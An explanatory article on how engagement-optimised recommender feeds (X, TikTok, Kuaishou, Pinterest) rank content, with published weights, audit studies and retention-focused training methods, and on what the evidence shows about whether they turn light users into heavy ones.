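# Engagement-optimising recommender systems and the progression from light to heavy use

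## How an engagement-optimised feed chooses what to show

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user of an online service sees. TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, Facebook and X all use one, usually to produce a feed, which is a scrolling list of videos or posts that differs from person to person. Most large feeds are engagement-optimised, meaning their operators build them to raise engagement, the measurable use of a service (watching, liking, commenting, sharing, coming back). Regulators and researchers have asked whether such feeds turn light users into heavy ones within weeks or months, and whether that harms them. Light and heavy users are people at the low and high ends of measured use, and each study sets its own cut-off.

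### From billions of items to one screen

A large service holds far too many items to assess each one closely every time somebody opens the app, so it works in stages, starting with rough methods that need little computation and ending with ones that need more. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, describe these stages on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. Several retrieval systems pick promising candidates from billions of videos. A ranking model then scores the hundreds that remain, and a last stage, "packing", arranges the results for variety and to meet business goals.

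The stages are easiest to see in the feed of X (formerly Twitter), because the company has published much of its code. X (2026) describes two sources of candidates. One holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches everybody else's posts using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model learns to assign to users and posts. The search multiplies each number in the user's list by the matching number in a post's list, adds up the products, and passes on the posts with the highest totals. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

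A second model then uses the user's recent likes, replies and shares to predict how likely they are to like, reply to, repost or report each remaining post, follow its author, and so on. The system combines these predictions into a ranking score and sorts the posts by it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one developer's walkthrough of the August 2026 version of the code, traces a request that gathers a few thousand posts, selects 50 and displays 35. The extra 15 replace any posts that a late safety check removes.

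The user then likes an item or scrolls past it. The system adds that response to the history it uses for its next predictions, and also uses the response to train later versions of the model.

### The ranking score

The usual way to combine the predictions is a weighted sum:

score = (weight₁ × predicted action₁) + (weight₂ × predicted action₂) + …

Each predicted action is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely this user is to take that action on this item. For quantities such as seconds of viewing, the prediction is an expected amount. Each weight reflects how much the service values that action compared with the others. Actions the service wants to avoid, such as reports, get negative weights.

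The Chinese short-video app Kuaishou also ranks videos by a weighted sum of predicted responses. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that multiplies eight predicted responses by eight weights and sends the user the six videos with the highest totals. A program trained to bring people back sooner sets new weights at each request, whereas X publishes most of its weights as constants.

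Predictions depend on the user and improve with better data. How much a reply is worth relative to a like depends on what the company is trying to achieve, and more data can't settle it. The example below shows how this choice affects whether a friend's photograph of a puppy or a provocative claim about cyclists appears at the top of one person's feed. The probabilities are invented. The two sets of weights were published by X, in 2023 and in August 2026, and every other term is left out.

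| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with like 0.5, reply 13.5 (2023) | Score with like 0.5, reply 5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.100 + 0.135 = 0.235 | 0.100 + 0.050 = 0.150 |
| Claim about cyclists | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.020 + 0.270 = 0.290 | 0.020 + 0.100 = 0.120 |

Switching from the older weights to the newer ones puts the puppy post first instead of the cyclists post, even though the user and the posts are the same. The order flips at the point where a reply counts sixteen times as much as a like.

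### The weights X has published

Twitter first released its code in March 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a click through to a profile. Social Media Today also lists a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. A reply therefore counted as much as 27 likes, and a reply that the author engaged with counted as much as 150 likes.

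X published the first version of its 2026 code on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. This version replaced nearly all the hand-written rules about what makes a post relevant with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the language model Grok. It did not include the weights, so it was unclear why some posts got so much prominence, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* pointed out. X added the weights on 13 August, in a release ten to fifteen times the size of the earlier code, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The main weights are from a Russian news report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), and the figure for viewing time is from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

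| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

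Each weight multiplies the probability that one particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. Many readers missed this, divided 234 by 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note to the code the next day to explain the mistake. According to Antipov's account of the note, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. On those figures, the report term subtracts, on average, less than half of what the like term adds.

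The system then adjusts the summed score in several ways. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5%, and later ones keep progressively less, approaching a minimum of 25%. This keeps one account from filling the feed.

The weights also keep changing. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's unofficial reading of each release, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" grew four times between August and early December 2026, to −55.72. The weight on a like also rose, to 0.708, so the penalty fell slightly relative to a like, from about 86 times its weight to about 79.

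One of these changes favours replies to friends, and X made it to reduce ragebait (posts written to provoke anger). In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, named the reply predictor as the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, because angry replies led to more of the same. Bier called the change a "15x boost", but the published code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large.

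Published code is only a partly reliable guide to how the live feed works. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of the older repository backwards from the user's screen and hit 13 dead ends, where the running code depended on a model, list or setting that X had not released. They also note that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it discloses. The August 2026 release fills in much more, but the users' data stays private. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* argues that data matters more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same behaviour will act more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of behaviour.

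### Signals, and the problem of the unseen item

Some of that behaviour is deliberate, such as a like, a follow or a comment, and these are called explicit signals. Implicit signals are by-products of using the app, such as how long a video played, whether the viewer skipped it and whether they opened the creator's page. Implicit signals are far more plentiful, because even a person who never likes anything watches some videos for longer than others.

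On a video app, the implicit signals can outweigh the others. Cai and colleagues predict eight user responses at Kuaishou, three of which concern viewing: watch time, a short view and a long view. Their measure of a user's immediate response adds the number of seconds watched to the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, so thirty seconds of watching counts as much as thirty likes.

Neither kind of signal directly shows what a person wants, because people also watch car crashes and reply to posts they despise. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of this mismatch on X, where the feed treated outrage as interest and showed users more of it.

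Learning from responses is also limited because users can respond only to what the system shows them. A model trained on those responses makes more certain predictions about the topics it already displays and learns nothing about the others. Su and colleagues call this a closed feedback loop and warn that it confines users to an ever narrower set of content. The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing items whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn about them. Exploration competes for slots with exploitation, which means showing whatever currently has the best prediction.

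The Google team explored less familiar videos by adding chance to the score. For each video, their method takes the predicted probability that the user will finish it, estimates how uncertain that prediction is, and ranks the video by a random draw from the range of plausible values. A familiar video gets nearly the same number every time, while a new one, with little evidence behind it, occasionally gets a high number and moves up the ranking. Over six weeks this raised the number of "satisfied" daily users, which the team estimated from satisfaction surveys, and users responded positively to 1.25% more distinct topics. X uses a cruder method that can lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed.

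Google's engineers justify exploration by arguing that it increases long-term use, even where it reduces engagement at first. When the system has little data on a light user's tastes, exploration is also a way to find out what might keep them engaged.

### How a platform decides what to launch

Engineers usually decide whether a new weight or model is better by running an A/B test. A program randomly assigns users to the existing version or the new one, and the team compares clicks, viewing time, survey answers or return visits between the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be chance comes from the change. With enough users, the test can detect tiny differences. Cai and colleagues, for example, treat a 0.1% rise in daily users as statistically significant.

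The method can miss effects in several ways, and the Google team ran into two of them. First, both groups draw on the same stock of videos, so when the new version helps an unknown video become popular, the old version benefits too and the comparison doesn't show the difference. To get round this, the team split the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users explored their own 5% of the stock. Over three months, the exploring group's stock produced roughly 50% more videos that went on to win large audiences. Second, exploration often looks neutral or harmful in an ordinary test because its benefits arrive after the test has ended, and the test would miss a slowly building harm for the same reason. An average can also hide a large change among a few people when the rest don't change.

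A test selects for whichever measure the company picks, and that measure has changed over time. Early systems largely optimised for clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails even when viewers left within seconds. In 2012 YouTube moved its recommendations towards watch time. In 2018 Facebook began to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", a weighted mix in which comments and exchanges between friends counted heavily. A former Facebook data scientist, quoted in NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, found Twitter's 2023 formula very similar. More recently, some platforms have optimised directly for retention, the share of users who come back after a set period such as a day. Cai and colleagues call retention the "ultimate goal" of short-video recommendation.

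Newer targets still include older ones, and X's formula still has a term for clicks. But the target has moved from the individual item towards the person's habits. Unlike a click on a single item, a return visit depends on everything the person saw in a session (one visit to the app, from opening it to leaving it) and on much outside it.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

If a woman watches short videos for 20 minutes a day in January and 70 minutes a day in May, her viewing records alone are enough to show that her use rose.

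The records can't show whether the recommender system caused the rise in her viewing. She may have lost her job in March, or her friends may have started sending her videos. Longer viewing also gives the system more to learn from, so better recommendations and heavier use would go together even if the extra time had some other cause. To isolate the system's effect, a researcher needs to compare similar people who have different feeds, ideally assigned at random. Platforms' own A/B tests do this, but a test of one engagement-optimised version against another measures only the effect of the change between them. Measuring the effect of having such a feed at all requires a comparison with something else, such as posts in chronological order.

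The rise in her viewing time doesn't show whether she was harmed, because the fifty extra minutes might have replaced either television or sleep. Judging harm requires data on her sleep, mood or work, or on whether she has tried to stop and failed, which addiction scales are meant to measure. She could also have been harmed without any rise, if her viewing had stayed at 20 minutes but the content had got worse.

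## TikTok's For You feed: learning from watching and skipping

TikTok opens on its For You feed, which plays one full-screen video at a time. The viewer either watches or swipes to the next one, so for nearly every video the app can time to the second when they decide to move on. On X, someone can scroll past ten posts without showing which ones they read.

Each swipe therefore gives TikTok a labelled example for training a predictive model. The example pairs the information available beforehand (the user, the video, the time of night) with what happened next, such as "watched 9 seconds out of 40". Short videos produce labels quickly. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, by Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), people browsed their own feeds in ten-minute sessions. Group averages ranged from 22 to 31 videos per session, or two to three labels a minute. A person who spends the same ten minutes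 on one long video produces one label. The 100 people who gave the researchers their viewing records saw an average of 332 videos a day, or more than 2,300 labels a week.

This creates a feedback loop in which watching produces training examples, the examples improve the predictions, and better predictions should lead to more watching. More watching certainly produces more data, but we need evidence to tell whether the extra data keeps improving the feed and whether a better feed keeps people watching for longer.

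### What ByteDance's engineers described

The two best-known accounts of the technology came from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, in 2021 and 2022. Both describe it as it was before TikTok's US business changed hands.

In December 2021 the New York Times columnist Ben Smith obtained "TikTok Algo 101", a document that engineers in Beijing had written for non-technical colleagues. The Times didn't publish it, but Gizmodo reported that a TikTok spokesperson had confirmed it was genuine. *How TikTok reads your mind*, Smith's article, lists the four goals in the document as "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". The "ultimate goal" was to add daily active users, and Inverse quotes Smith as explaining that the company pursued this by optimising for retention and time spent. The Verge Today (2021) summarises the document's simplified scoring formula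 as a combination of likes, comments, watch time and whether a video was played.

The engineers didn't want to show people only their favourite subject, because a user who kept getting the same kind of video "would quickly get bored and close the app". The system might therefore insert a "forced recommendation" of something new. Exploration was a way to prevent boredom as well as to learn about a user's tastes.

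Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document for the Times, called it "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". He attributed TikTok's advantage to huge volumes of data, highly engaged users and a setting where people are happy to let an algorithm choose (quoted in FlowingData, 2021).

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) explains how ByteDance could learn from such data within minutes. The paper names BytePlus Recommend, a ByteDance product for other businesses, as a place where the system runs. It doesn't name TikTok, so it is evidence of what the company could do by 2022 but doesn't establish how the For You feed works.

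Engineers traditionally train a recommendation model on a large store of past data and then deploy it, and it slowly goes out of date. Monolith keeps training while it serves users. One data stream records what people do, and another records the information the system had when it made each recommendation. A program matches records from the two streams, using a key unique to each request, to create labelled examples. The training computers adjust the model as the examples arrive, and about once a minute they send the changes to the computers that make live recommendations.

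Only part of the model changes that fast. In any given minute, the system receives new data about a small fraction of users and items, so it sends only the embeddings that have changed. Liu and colleagues calculate that 100,000 updated embeddings take up about 400 megabytes, whereas a whole model can take up several terabytes. The rest of the neural network changes more slowly, so the system updates it once a day, when traffic is lowest.

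The benefit of rapid retraining varied a lot between their tests. On a public dataset of advertising clicks, they measured how often a model would score a random clicked advert above a random unclicked one. The figure was about 79.4% without refreshing the model, 79.66% with a refresh every five hours and 79.80% with one every half hour, so refreshing every five hours gave most of the gain. A live A/B test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models found a much larger improvement, of 14% to 18% on the same type of measure. Neither test involved ranking videos. A feed can also react quickly without rapid retraining if its model takes a person's latest swipes as input.

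In January 2026 control of the US app's data and algorithm passed to a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX hold 15% each, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. According to Silver Lake's announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the venture will "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on US user data in Oracle's cloud. Fortune (2026) reported that the venture would use only US data. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) pointed out that the announcement left unclear who owns the algorithm.

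The US Justice Department concluded that federal employees could have the new version on their work phones, partly because the venture was revising the algorithm. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) cites a letter from the venture's general counsel as its evidence for the revision. Retraining the model on American data needn't change which actions it predicts or how much each one counts. One expert told Harvard Law Today that the Chinese, American and worldwide apps are "very similar in terms of how they actually operate". All the studies below used data from before the change, so they can't show whether American feeds now work differently.

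### How much past behaviour explains

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues estimated how much of a feed TikTok bases on a person's earlier behaviour. They took the first 1,000 videos in the records of 220 real users and looked for links between each video and what the person had done before. For example, among the previous 50 videos, the user might have liked or finished one with the same creator or a shared hashtag. They labelled linked videos "exploit" and the rest "explore".

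Slightly more than half of the videos had a link. Popular hashtags produce some links by accident, so the team shuffled the videos between users and found that 20% still had one. Five bots that followed simple preset rules and mostly chose at random had links for 31% of their videos. Allowing for accidental links, the researchers concluded that TikTok drew on known interests for 30% to 50% of videos. They also placed each video in other users' records. A video that counted as "exploit" for one user would have counted as "exploit" for only about 17% of the others, which suggests that most of the links were personal.

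The share of linked videos levelled off after about 100 videos and stayed flat up to the thousandth. The early rise is partly a product of the method, because a person's first few videos have few earlier ones to match. By this measure, feeds didn't keep getting more personal as TikTok gathered more data, though hashtags may be too crude to pick up finer matching.

The researchers then compared 40 users with highly personalised feeds with 40 at the low end of the scale. The first group liked 14% of the videos they saw, against 3% for the second, and got 30% of their videos from accounts they followed, against 2%. The groups differed less in how much of each video they watched, averaging 93% and 84%. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that likes and follows are the main drivers of personalisation. However, the method itself produces some of this result, because every like gives later videos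 another way to count as "exploit". A person who likes a lot of videos will therefore score higher even if TikTok ignores the likes.

Researchers can avoid that problem by using bots and changing one behaviour at a time. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran bots in pairs in January and February 2025. Each bot opened a new account and scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. One bot in the pair treated every video alike, while the other liked some videos, followed some creators or watched some videos for longer. Watching for longer had the strongest effect on the feed, and following creators had the second strongest. The team was trying to reproduce an earlier audit by Boeker and Urman, which had found that following had the strongest effect.

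The new ranking may itself be an artefact. When the team requested the bots' data from TikTok, the viewing histories were almost complete, but most accounts had no record of their likes and follows. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website. If the likes never reached the recommender, the study couldn't measure how strongly it responds to them. The effect of watching was also small, about 2% on the team's measure of overlap between feeds, and a different measure gave a different result. TikTok banned 20 of the accounts during or after the study.

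Masood and colleagues examined more than 83,000 real likes and found that the ten videos before a like resembled the liked video more closely than the ten after it. If tapping "like" changed what came next, as many users believe, the later videos should have been more similar. The difference was in the same direction over 50 and 100 videos, though much smaller. People may tap "like" towards the end of a run of similar videos, or the feed may switch to other content after a like. TikTok also loads videos in batches of five to eleven, at least on its website, so it has often picked the next few before the user reacts. A like could still have an effect that builds up over weeks, which this comparison wouldn't detect.

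### Narrow days and broad months

Hashtags can be misleading because unrelated videos sometimes share them. In the study by Masood and colleagues, one video tagged "reddye" was about hair and another was about food colouring. The team therefore used an AI model that processes images and sound to turn 2.65 million videos into lists of numbers, then sorted them into 100 content clusters, or groups of similar videos. One cluster contains pets, another has make-up and hair tutorials, and another has people talking into microphones. As a check, 22 volunteers looked at two pairs of videos and guessed which pair came from the same cluster. They were right 85% of the time.

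A feed can be narrow on any one day and quite varied over half a year. On an average day, a user's feed included videos from about 52 clusters, but the user spent half of their viewing time on five. By the following day, about four of those five had changed. Over six months, the top five clusters took up only 22% of viewing time.

Some of this turnover would happen even if a person's tastes never changed, because a few long videos can push a cluster into one day's top five. The ranking is based on viewing time, which depends on both what TikTok offered and what the person was in the mood for. The clusters also reflect format as well as subject, so someone who watched videos about heartbreak all week could appear to have changed interests if Monday's videos showed people with microphones and Tuesday's showed people cooking.

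Rotation fits the warning about boredom in the 2021 document. Participants in the browsing sessions rated the videos slightly higher when the mix of clusters differed from their own history. The order of videos seemed to matter too. Masood and colleagues used a browser extension to secretly hide a random 30% of videos from 34 people, who rated the session 4.79 out of 7 for engagement, compared with 5.26 for the untouched feed. Hiding 5% made no detectable difference in a group of 21. Random deletions shouldn't make the average video worse, so the researchers suspect the deletions disrupted TikTok's spacing of similar videos.

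The viewing records also partly support the feedback loop. Over the months, people saw less popular videos (the average number of likes per video fell by about 617 a day) and spent more time watching. Masood and colleagues think TikTok was learning people's niche tastes and holding their attention better as a result. But they had no comparison group whose feeds had stopped adapting, and they recruited only regular users, which leaves out anyone who had lost interest and quit. If some people gradually watch more and others quit, a sample of those who remain will show rising use regardless of what the algorithm does.

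Much about viewing remains hard to predict. The researchers used the content of videos to predict, with about 70% accuracy, whether a person would watch more than a tenth of one. TikTok has far more data and may well do better.

### Getting into a rabbit hole, and out again

Averages across 100 people can hide someone who gets stuck in a rabbit hole, a run of increasingly similar recommendations on one theme that is hard to leave. For its report *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), Amnesty International tried to enter one on purpose. It opened three accounts in France, registered each as a 13-year-old, watched every post about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else. TikTok drew the accounts into depressive content within an hour, and within three to four hours it was showing them videos that romanticised suicide or in which young people said they intended to end their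 lives.

The researchers then created automated copies of one of the accounts. New accounts watched parts of a history of up to 387 of its videos, each for the same length of time as before. After waiting 30 minutes for TikTok to update, the researchers collected at least 201 recommendations per copy. They sent back no more watching or skipping during this stage, so nothing a copy did after the cloned history ended could affect its recommendations. They varied the proportion of sad videos in that history and also ran accounts that had watched only harmless videos.

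The three original accounts replayed every sad video and skipped all the others for three hours, which few real 13-year-olds would do. The tests show what TikTok will serve to an account that behaves this consistently, but not how many children get similar feeds. TikTok did not respond to the findings before publication. Amnesty International asked the European Commission, which had been investigating TikTok since February 2024, to take the findings into account.

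The Amnesty accounts never tried to leave a topic, but The Washington Post examined how hard that is, using the viewing histories of nearly 900 American users. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* reports the results. For each video on a topic such as cats, the Post calculated the difference between the number of videos on that topic in the 50 the user saw before it and the number in the 50 after it. It then averaged the differences separately for videos that users watched at least 90% of and videos they skipped.

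Dividing the average rise after a full view by the average fall after a skip gives the number of skips needed to undo one view. The rises and falls in the example below are invented, but the last column matches what the Post found.

| Topic | Change after a full view | Change after a skip | Skips to undo one view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | +0.65 videos | −0.50 videos | 1.3 |
| Mental health | +1.10 videos | −0.50 videos | 2.2 |

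The figure for politics was also 1.3. A high number can mean that watching adds a lot of videos or that skipping removes few, and the Post found that mental health content was both easier to attract and harder to get rid of. Even the figure for cats is above one, so a person who watches half of the cat videos and skips the other half will tend to get more of them. If the effects simply add up, a person would have to skip about 57% of cat videos to keep their number steady, and about 69% of mental health videos.

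Amy Russell, one of the users in the analysis, first saw videos about ADHD on TikTok and later got a diagnosis that she credits with changing her life. She then wanted the videos to stop. About one in eleven videos on her feed were about mental health, and scrolling past them didn't seem to help.

A TikTok spokesperson called the Post's method incomplete and said it doesn't "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works". One weakness of the method is that people choose which videos to finish. Someone who has just had a panic attack might finish a video about anxiety, search for more and follow a therapist. The next 50 videos would reflect all of that, but the Post's measure would attribute the whole change to finishing the one video.

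Even if the pattern is real, it could have several explanations. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who worked with the Post on a parallel project, suggests that mental health may be a topic "that a user only wants to engage with sometimes". A person might want ADHD videos on a quiet evening but skip them at lunch with colleagues. The skip would then be weak evidence of lost interest, and an accurate system should discount it. Stevie Chancellor of the University of Minnesota suggests a commercial reason, that people who see a lot of this content may stay longer or spend more money later. She also allows that the effect could be completely unintentional.

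Viewing histories could help distinguish between these explanations. If Edelson is right, people who skip several mental health videos should often come back and finish later ones by choice, and other occasional interests should be just as persistent. Chancellor's commercial explanation would need evidence that showing more of the topic increases viewing or spending, which TikTok could get from an A/B test.

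Neither explanation helps a user who really wants to stop, because a skip looks the same whether it means "not now" or "never again". TikTok has a "not interested" button for this, along with keyword filters and an option to reset the feed. Kailey Stephen-Lane, who took a break from the app because it was worsening her obsessive compulsive disorder, told the Post that the button no longer seemed to work. A newer menu lets users turn 12 topics up or down, but mental health isn't one of them.

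## Recommenders trained to bring people back more often

The program that sets Kuaishou's ranking weights learns from return visits, whereas most ranking formulas predict how a person will respond to a single item. The company's engineers described the method, RLUR (Reinforcement Learning for User Retention), in 2023, when it had already been running across the whole app for a long time.

### The hours until the next visit

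Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program observes a situation (the state), chooses an action and receives a score (the reward) for the result. Over many rounds, it shifts towards actions that lead to a higher total reward, even when part of that reward arrives long after the action.

At Kuaishou, a round begins each time the app requests more videos. The state includes the user's age, gender and location, statistics on their past behaviour, the videos from their last three requests and their responses to them, and the features of the candidate videos. The action is a set of eight ranking weights, each between 0 and 4. Three apply to predicted viewing, and the other five apply to a predicted like, follow, share, comment and visit to the creator's page. The program affects the choice of videos only through these weights, which set, for each user at each request,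 how much a likely comment counts relative to a likely long view.

The main thing the program learns from is the returning time, which Cai and colleagues define as the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. If someone closes the app at 11 p.m. and opens it again at 7 a.m., the returning time is eight hours. Shorter gaps are better, so the program tries to make the total as small as possible:

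total = T₁ + 0.95 × T₂ + 0.95² × T₃ + …

T₁ is the gap after the current session, T₂ the gap after the next one, and so on. The discount factor of 0.95 makes later gaps count for less. The example below compares two invented return patterns over four gaps.

| Gaps between sessions (hours) | Next gap only | Total with a discount of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 24, 24, 24, 24 | 24 | 24 + 22.8 + 21.7 + 20.6 = 89.0 |
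| 30, 24, 12, 8 | 30 | 30 + 22.8 + 10.8 + 6.9 = 70.5 |

A program that counted only the next gap would rate the first pattern higher. If it also counted later gaps at a discount, it would rate the second pattern higher despite its slow start, because this person is going from opening the app daily to opening it two or three times a day. Counting later gaps also brought users back sooner in a simulator that Cai and colleagues built from recorded behaviour. Simulated users returned after 2.001 days on average when a simplified version of RLUR counted only the next gap, and after 1.961 days when it also counted later gaps at a discount of 0.9.

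The discount applies per session rather than per day, so the program's time horizon depends on how often the user opens the app. A gap 14 sessions away counts about half as much as the next one. Those 14 sessions take two weeks for someone who opens the app once a day, but two days for someone who opens it seven times a day.

Returning time is hard to learn from because it arrives only once per session, hours or days after the videos that may have influenced it. RLUR therefore also uses the user's immediate response to the videos as a reward, with the same weight as returning time. Weekends and outside events also affect when people come back. To reduce this noise, a separate model estimates how soon each person would return, and RLUR trains on the ratio of the actual returning time to the estimate. A person expected back after ten hours who returns after five gets the same score as a person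 expected back after two hours who returns after one.

Heavy users also complicate training, because they come back quickly whatever the app shows them. If a single policy (a rule for choosing weights) were trained on everyone, their data would dominate, and weights that suit them may not suit other users. Cai and colleagues therefore train one policy for high-activity users and another for low-activity users, though they don't give the cut-off between the groups. Part of Kuaishou's system thus works specifically on shortening the gaps between light users' visits.

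The live test randomly assigned users to RLUR or to a standard search method for tuning ranking weights. App openings in the RLUR group rose gradually relative to the comparison group for 80 days, climbed sharply until day 100 and then settled at 0.45% higher. The number of daily users ended up 0.2% higher, one-day retention 0.053% higher and seven-day retention 0.063% higher.

### What a gain of 0.45% means for one person

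If the effect were the same for everyone, a person who opened Kuaishou ten times a day would open it one extra time about every 22 days. The relative gain in retention is smaller, at 0.053%. If 75% of users normally return the next day, that gain would bring back about four more people in every 10,000.

Ordinary fluctuations in return rates are far bigger than RLUR's effect. *AURO* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system trained on returning time, which a popular short-video platform has also launched in full. In a sample from that platform, the chance that a user would come back the next day was about 70% in one week and 81% in another. Only a randomised test with a huge number of users could detect an effect as small as RLUR's.

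But openings would also rise by 0.45% if one typical user in 200 opened the app 90% more often and nobody else changed, or could if some people used it much more and others slightly less. Cai and colleagues don't report how the gain was spread across users or give separate results for light and heavy users, so the test can't show whether RLUR turned any light users into heavy ones.

The comparison group also had an engagement-optimised feed, so the 0.45% doesn't include any effect of having such a feed at all. Gains may also accumulate. Ten successive launches that each raised openings by 0.45% would together raise them by about 4.6%, if the effects lasted and didn't overlap.

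### Learning from people whose use rises

RLUR rewards shorter gaps between visits, and the recommender learns which users' gaps can be shortened. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022), another method developed with Kuaishou, builds the move from light to heavy use into the reward itself. A "teacher", which can be a person or a simple program, compares two users' histories and marks the better one. In the paper's example, the teacher prefers a user who over time visits more often and watches more on each visit to one who drifts away.

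A neural network then learns to score each step of a history so that the preferred histories get higher totals. If two histories have totals A and B, the modelled chance that the teacher prefers the first is e^A / (e^A + e^B), where e is about 2.718. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance and a lead of two points gives 88%. The recommender then trains on these scores.

The researchers' labels assume that a user whose activity rises is "satisfied with the current recommendation policy". But activity might also rise in someone who keeps trying and failing to cut down. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that it is a mistake to build these systems on inferring what people want from what they do, and that this helps explain why many users seem to regret the time they spend on them. On that view, better training would make the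 problem worse, since the program would get better at producing behaviour that is wrongly taken as a sign of satisfaction.

Pinterest, where people browse and save images, has studied how often light users become regular ones. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) start with people who were active on at most one day in each of two consecutive weeks. They then choose a "pivot day" and count a person as having made the transition if they are active on at least three days in each of the two weeks after it. About 4% of the light users do so.

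The 4% may include light users who started visiting more often for reasons unrelated to the recommender, such as planning a wedding. The definition also covers only the previous two weeks, so a regular user who resumed after a fortnight's holiday would count. And because it counts days rather than hours, five minutes on each of three days is enough. The 4% describes a move from rare to regular use, which is well short of what most people would call heavy use.

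The researchers looked for behaviour on the pivot day that predicted the transition. People who see more Pins click and save more of them, so the team divided the count of each action by the number of Pins shown, then subtracted the person's usual recent rate. Someone who usually saves 1 Pin in 100 but saves 4 in 100 on the pivot day scores +0.03. A model that combined many such measures distinguished people who went on to make the transition from those who didn't moderately well. Given one person from each group, it rated the first as more likely to make the transition 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

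Saving Pins and moving from one Pin to another through the related images that Pinterest suggests both predicted the transition. Exploring several subjects in depth also predicted it, but briefly touching on many subjects was associated with a lower chance of it once the team had allowed for how much each person saw. Wang and colleagues call any chain of related Pins a "rabbit hole", whether or not it is hard to leave, and try to encourage such chains.

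### From predictors to rewards

The team turned these patterns into three rewards. One adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation during the rest of the session, with later actions counting for less. For example, with invented values of 1 for each action and 0.9 for the discount, a save at the next step and a download two steps after that give 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The ranking model learns to predict this total for each Pin, and engineers add the prediction to the usual weighted sum. They tune the weights to improve retention while holding immediate engagement steady.

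Another reward is negative and lowers the score of Pins that a person is likely to open and abandon almost at once, without saving or exploring anything afterwards. The last reward is for engaging with new interests. Pinterest represents a person's existing interests as groups of similar Pins, and when the person engages with a Pin unlike any of these groups, that example counts double in training.

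Pinterest tested each reward on its home feed for about a month, using 1.5% of traffic. A "successful session" includes at least one action such as a save, a search or a click through to another site. "Core" users are the more regular ones.

| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, others | Time spent, core users | Time spent, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
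| Penalty for abandoned Pins | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

The deeper-session reward also raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%. Its effect on successful sessions was twice as large among less regular users as among core users. This is the best evidence in either company's tests that a return-focused reward can have a larger effect on lighter users, but both effects were very small. Wang and colleagues don't report whether more people went from one active day a week to three, even though they chose the rewards by studying that transition.

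Pinterest first applied the penalty to any Pin that a user closed within a second. Overall figures for the home feed improved even though less regular users began to engage less and return less often. These users often save or explore after a shorter look, so the engineers cut the limit to half a second for them. Activity then rose among both these users and more regular ones.

The A/B tests show that adding the rewards caused people to use Pinterest slightly more. Wang and colleagues propose that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, longer sessions to a faster return, and a faster return to retention. The tests don't establish this explanation, and the evidence for it is observational, as they acknowledge. People whose sessions lasted more than five minutes came back a median of 2.2 hours sooner than people with shorter sessions, but someone redecorating a kitchen has a reason both to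 browse for longer and to return that evening.

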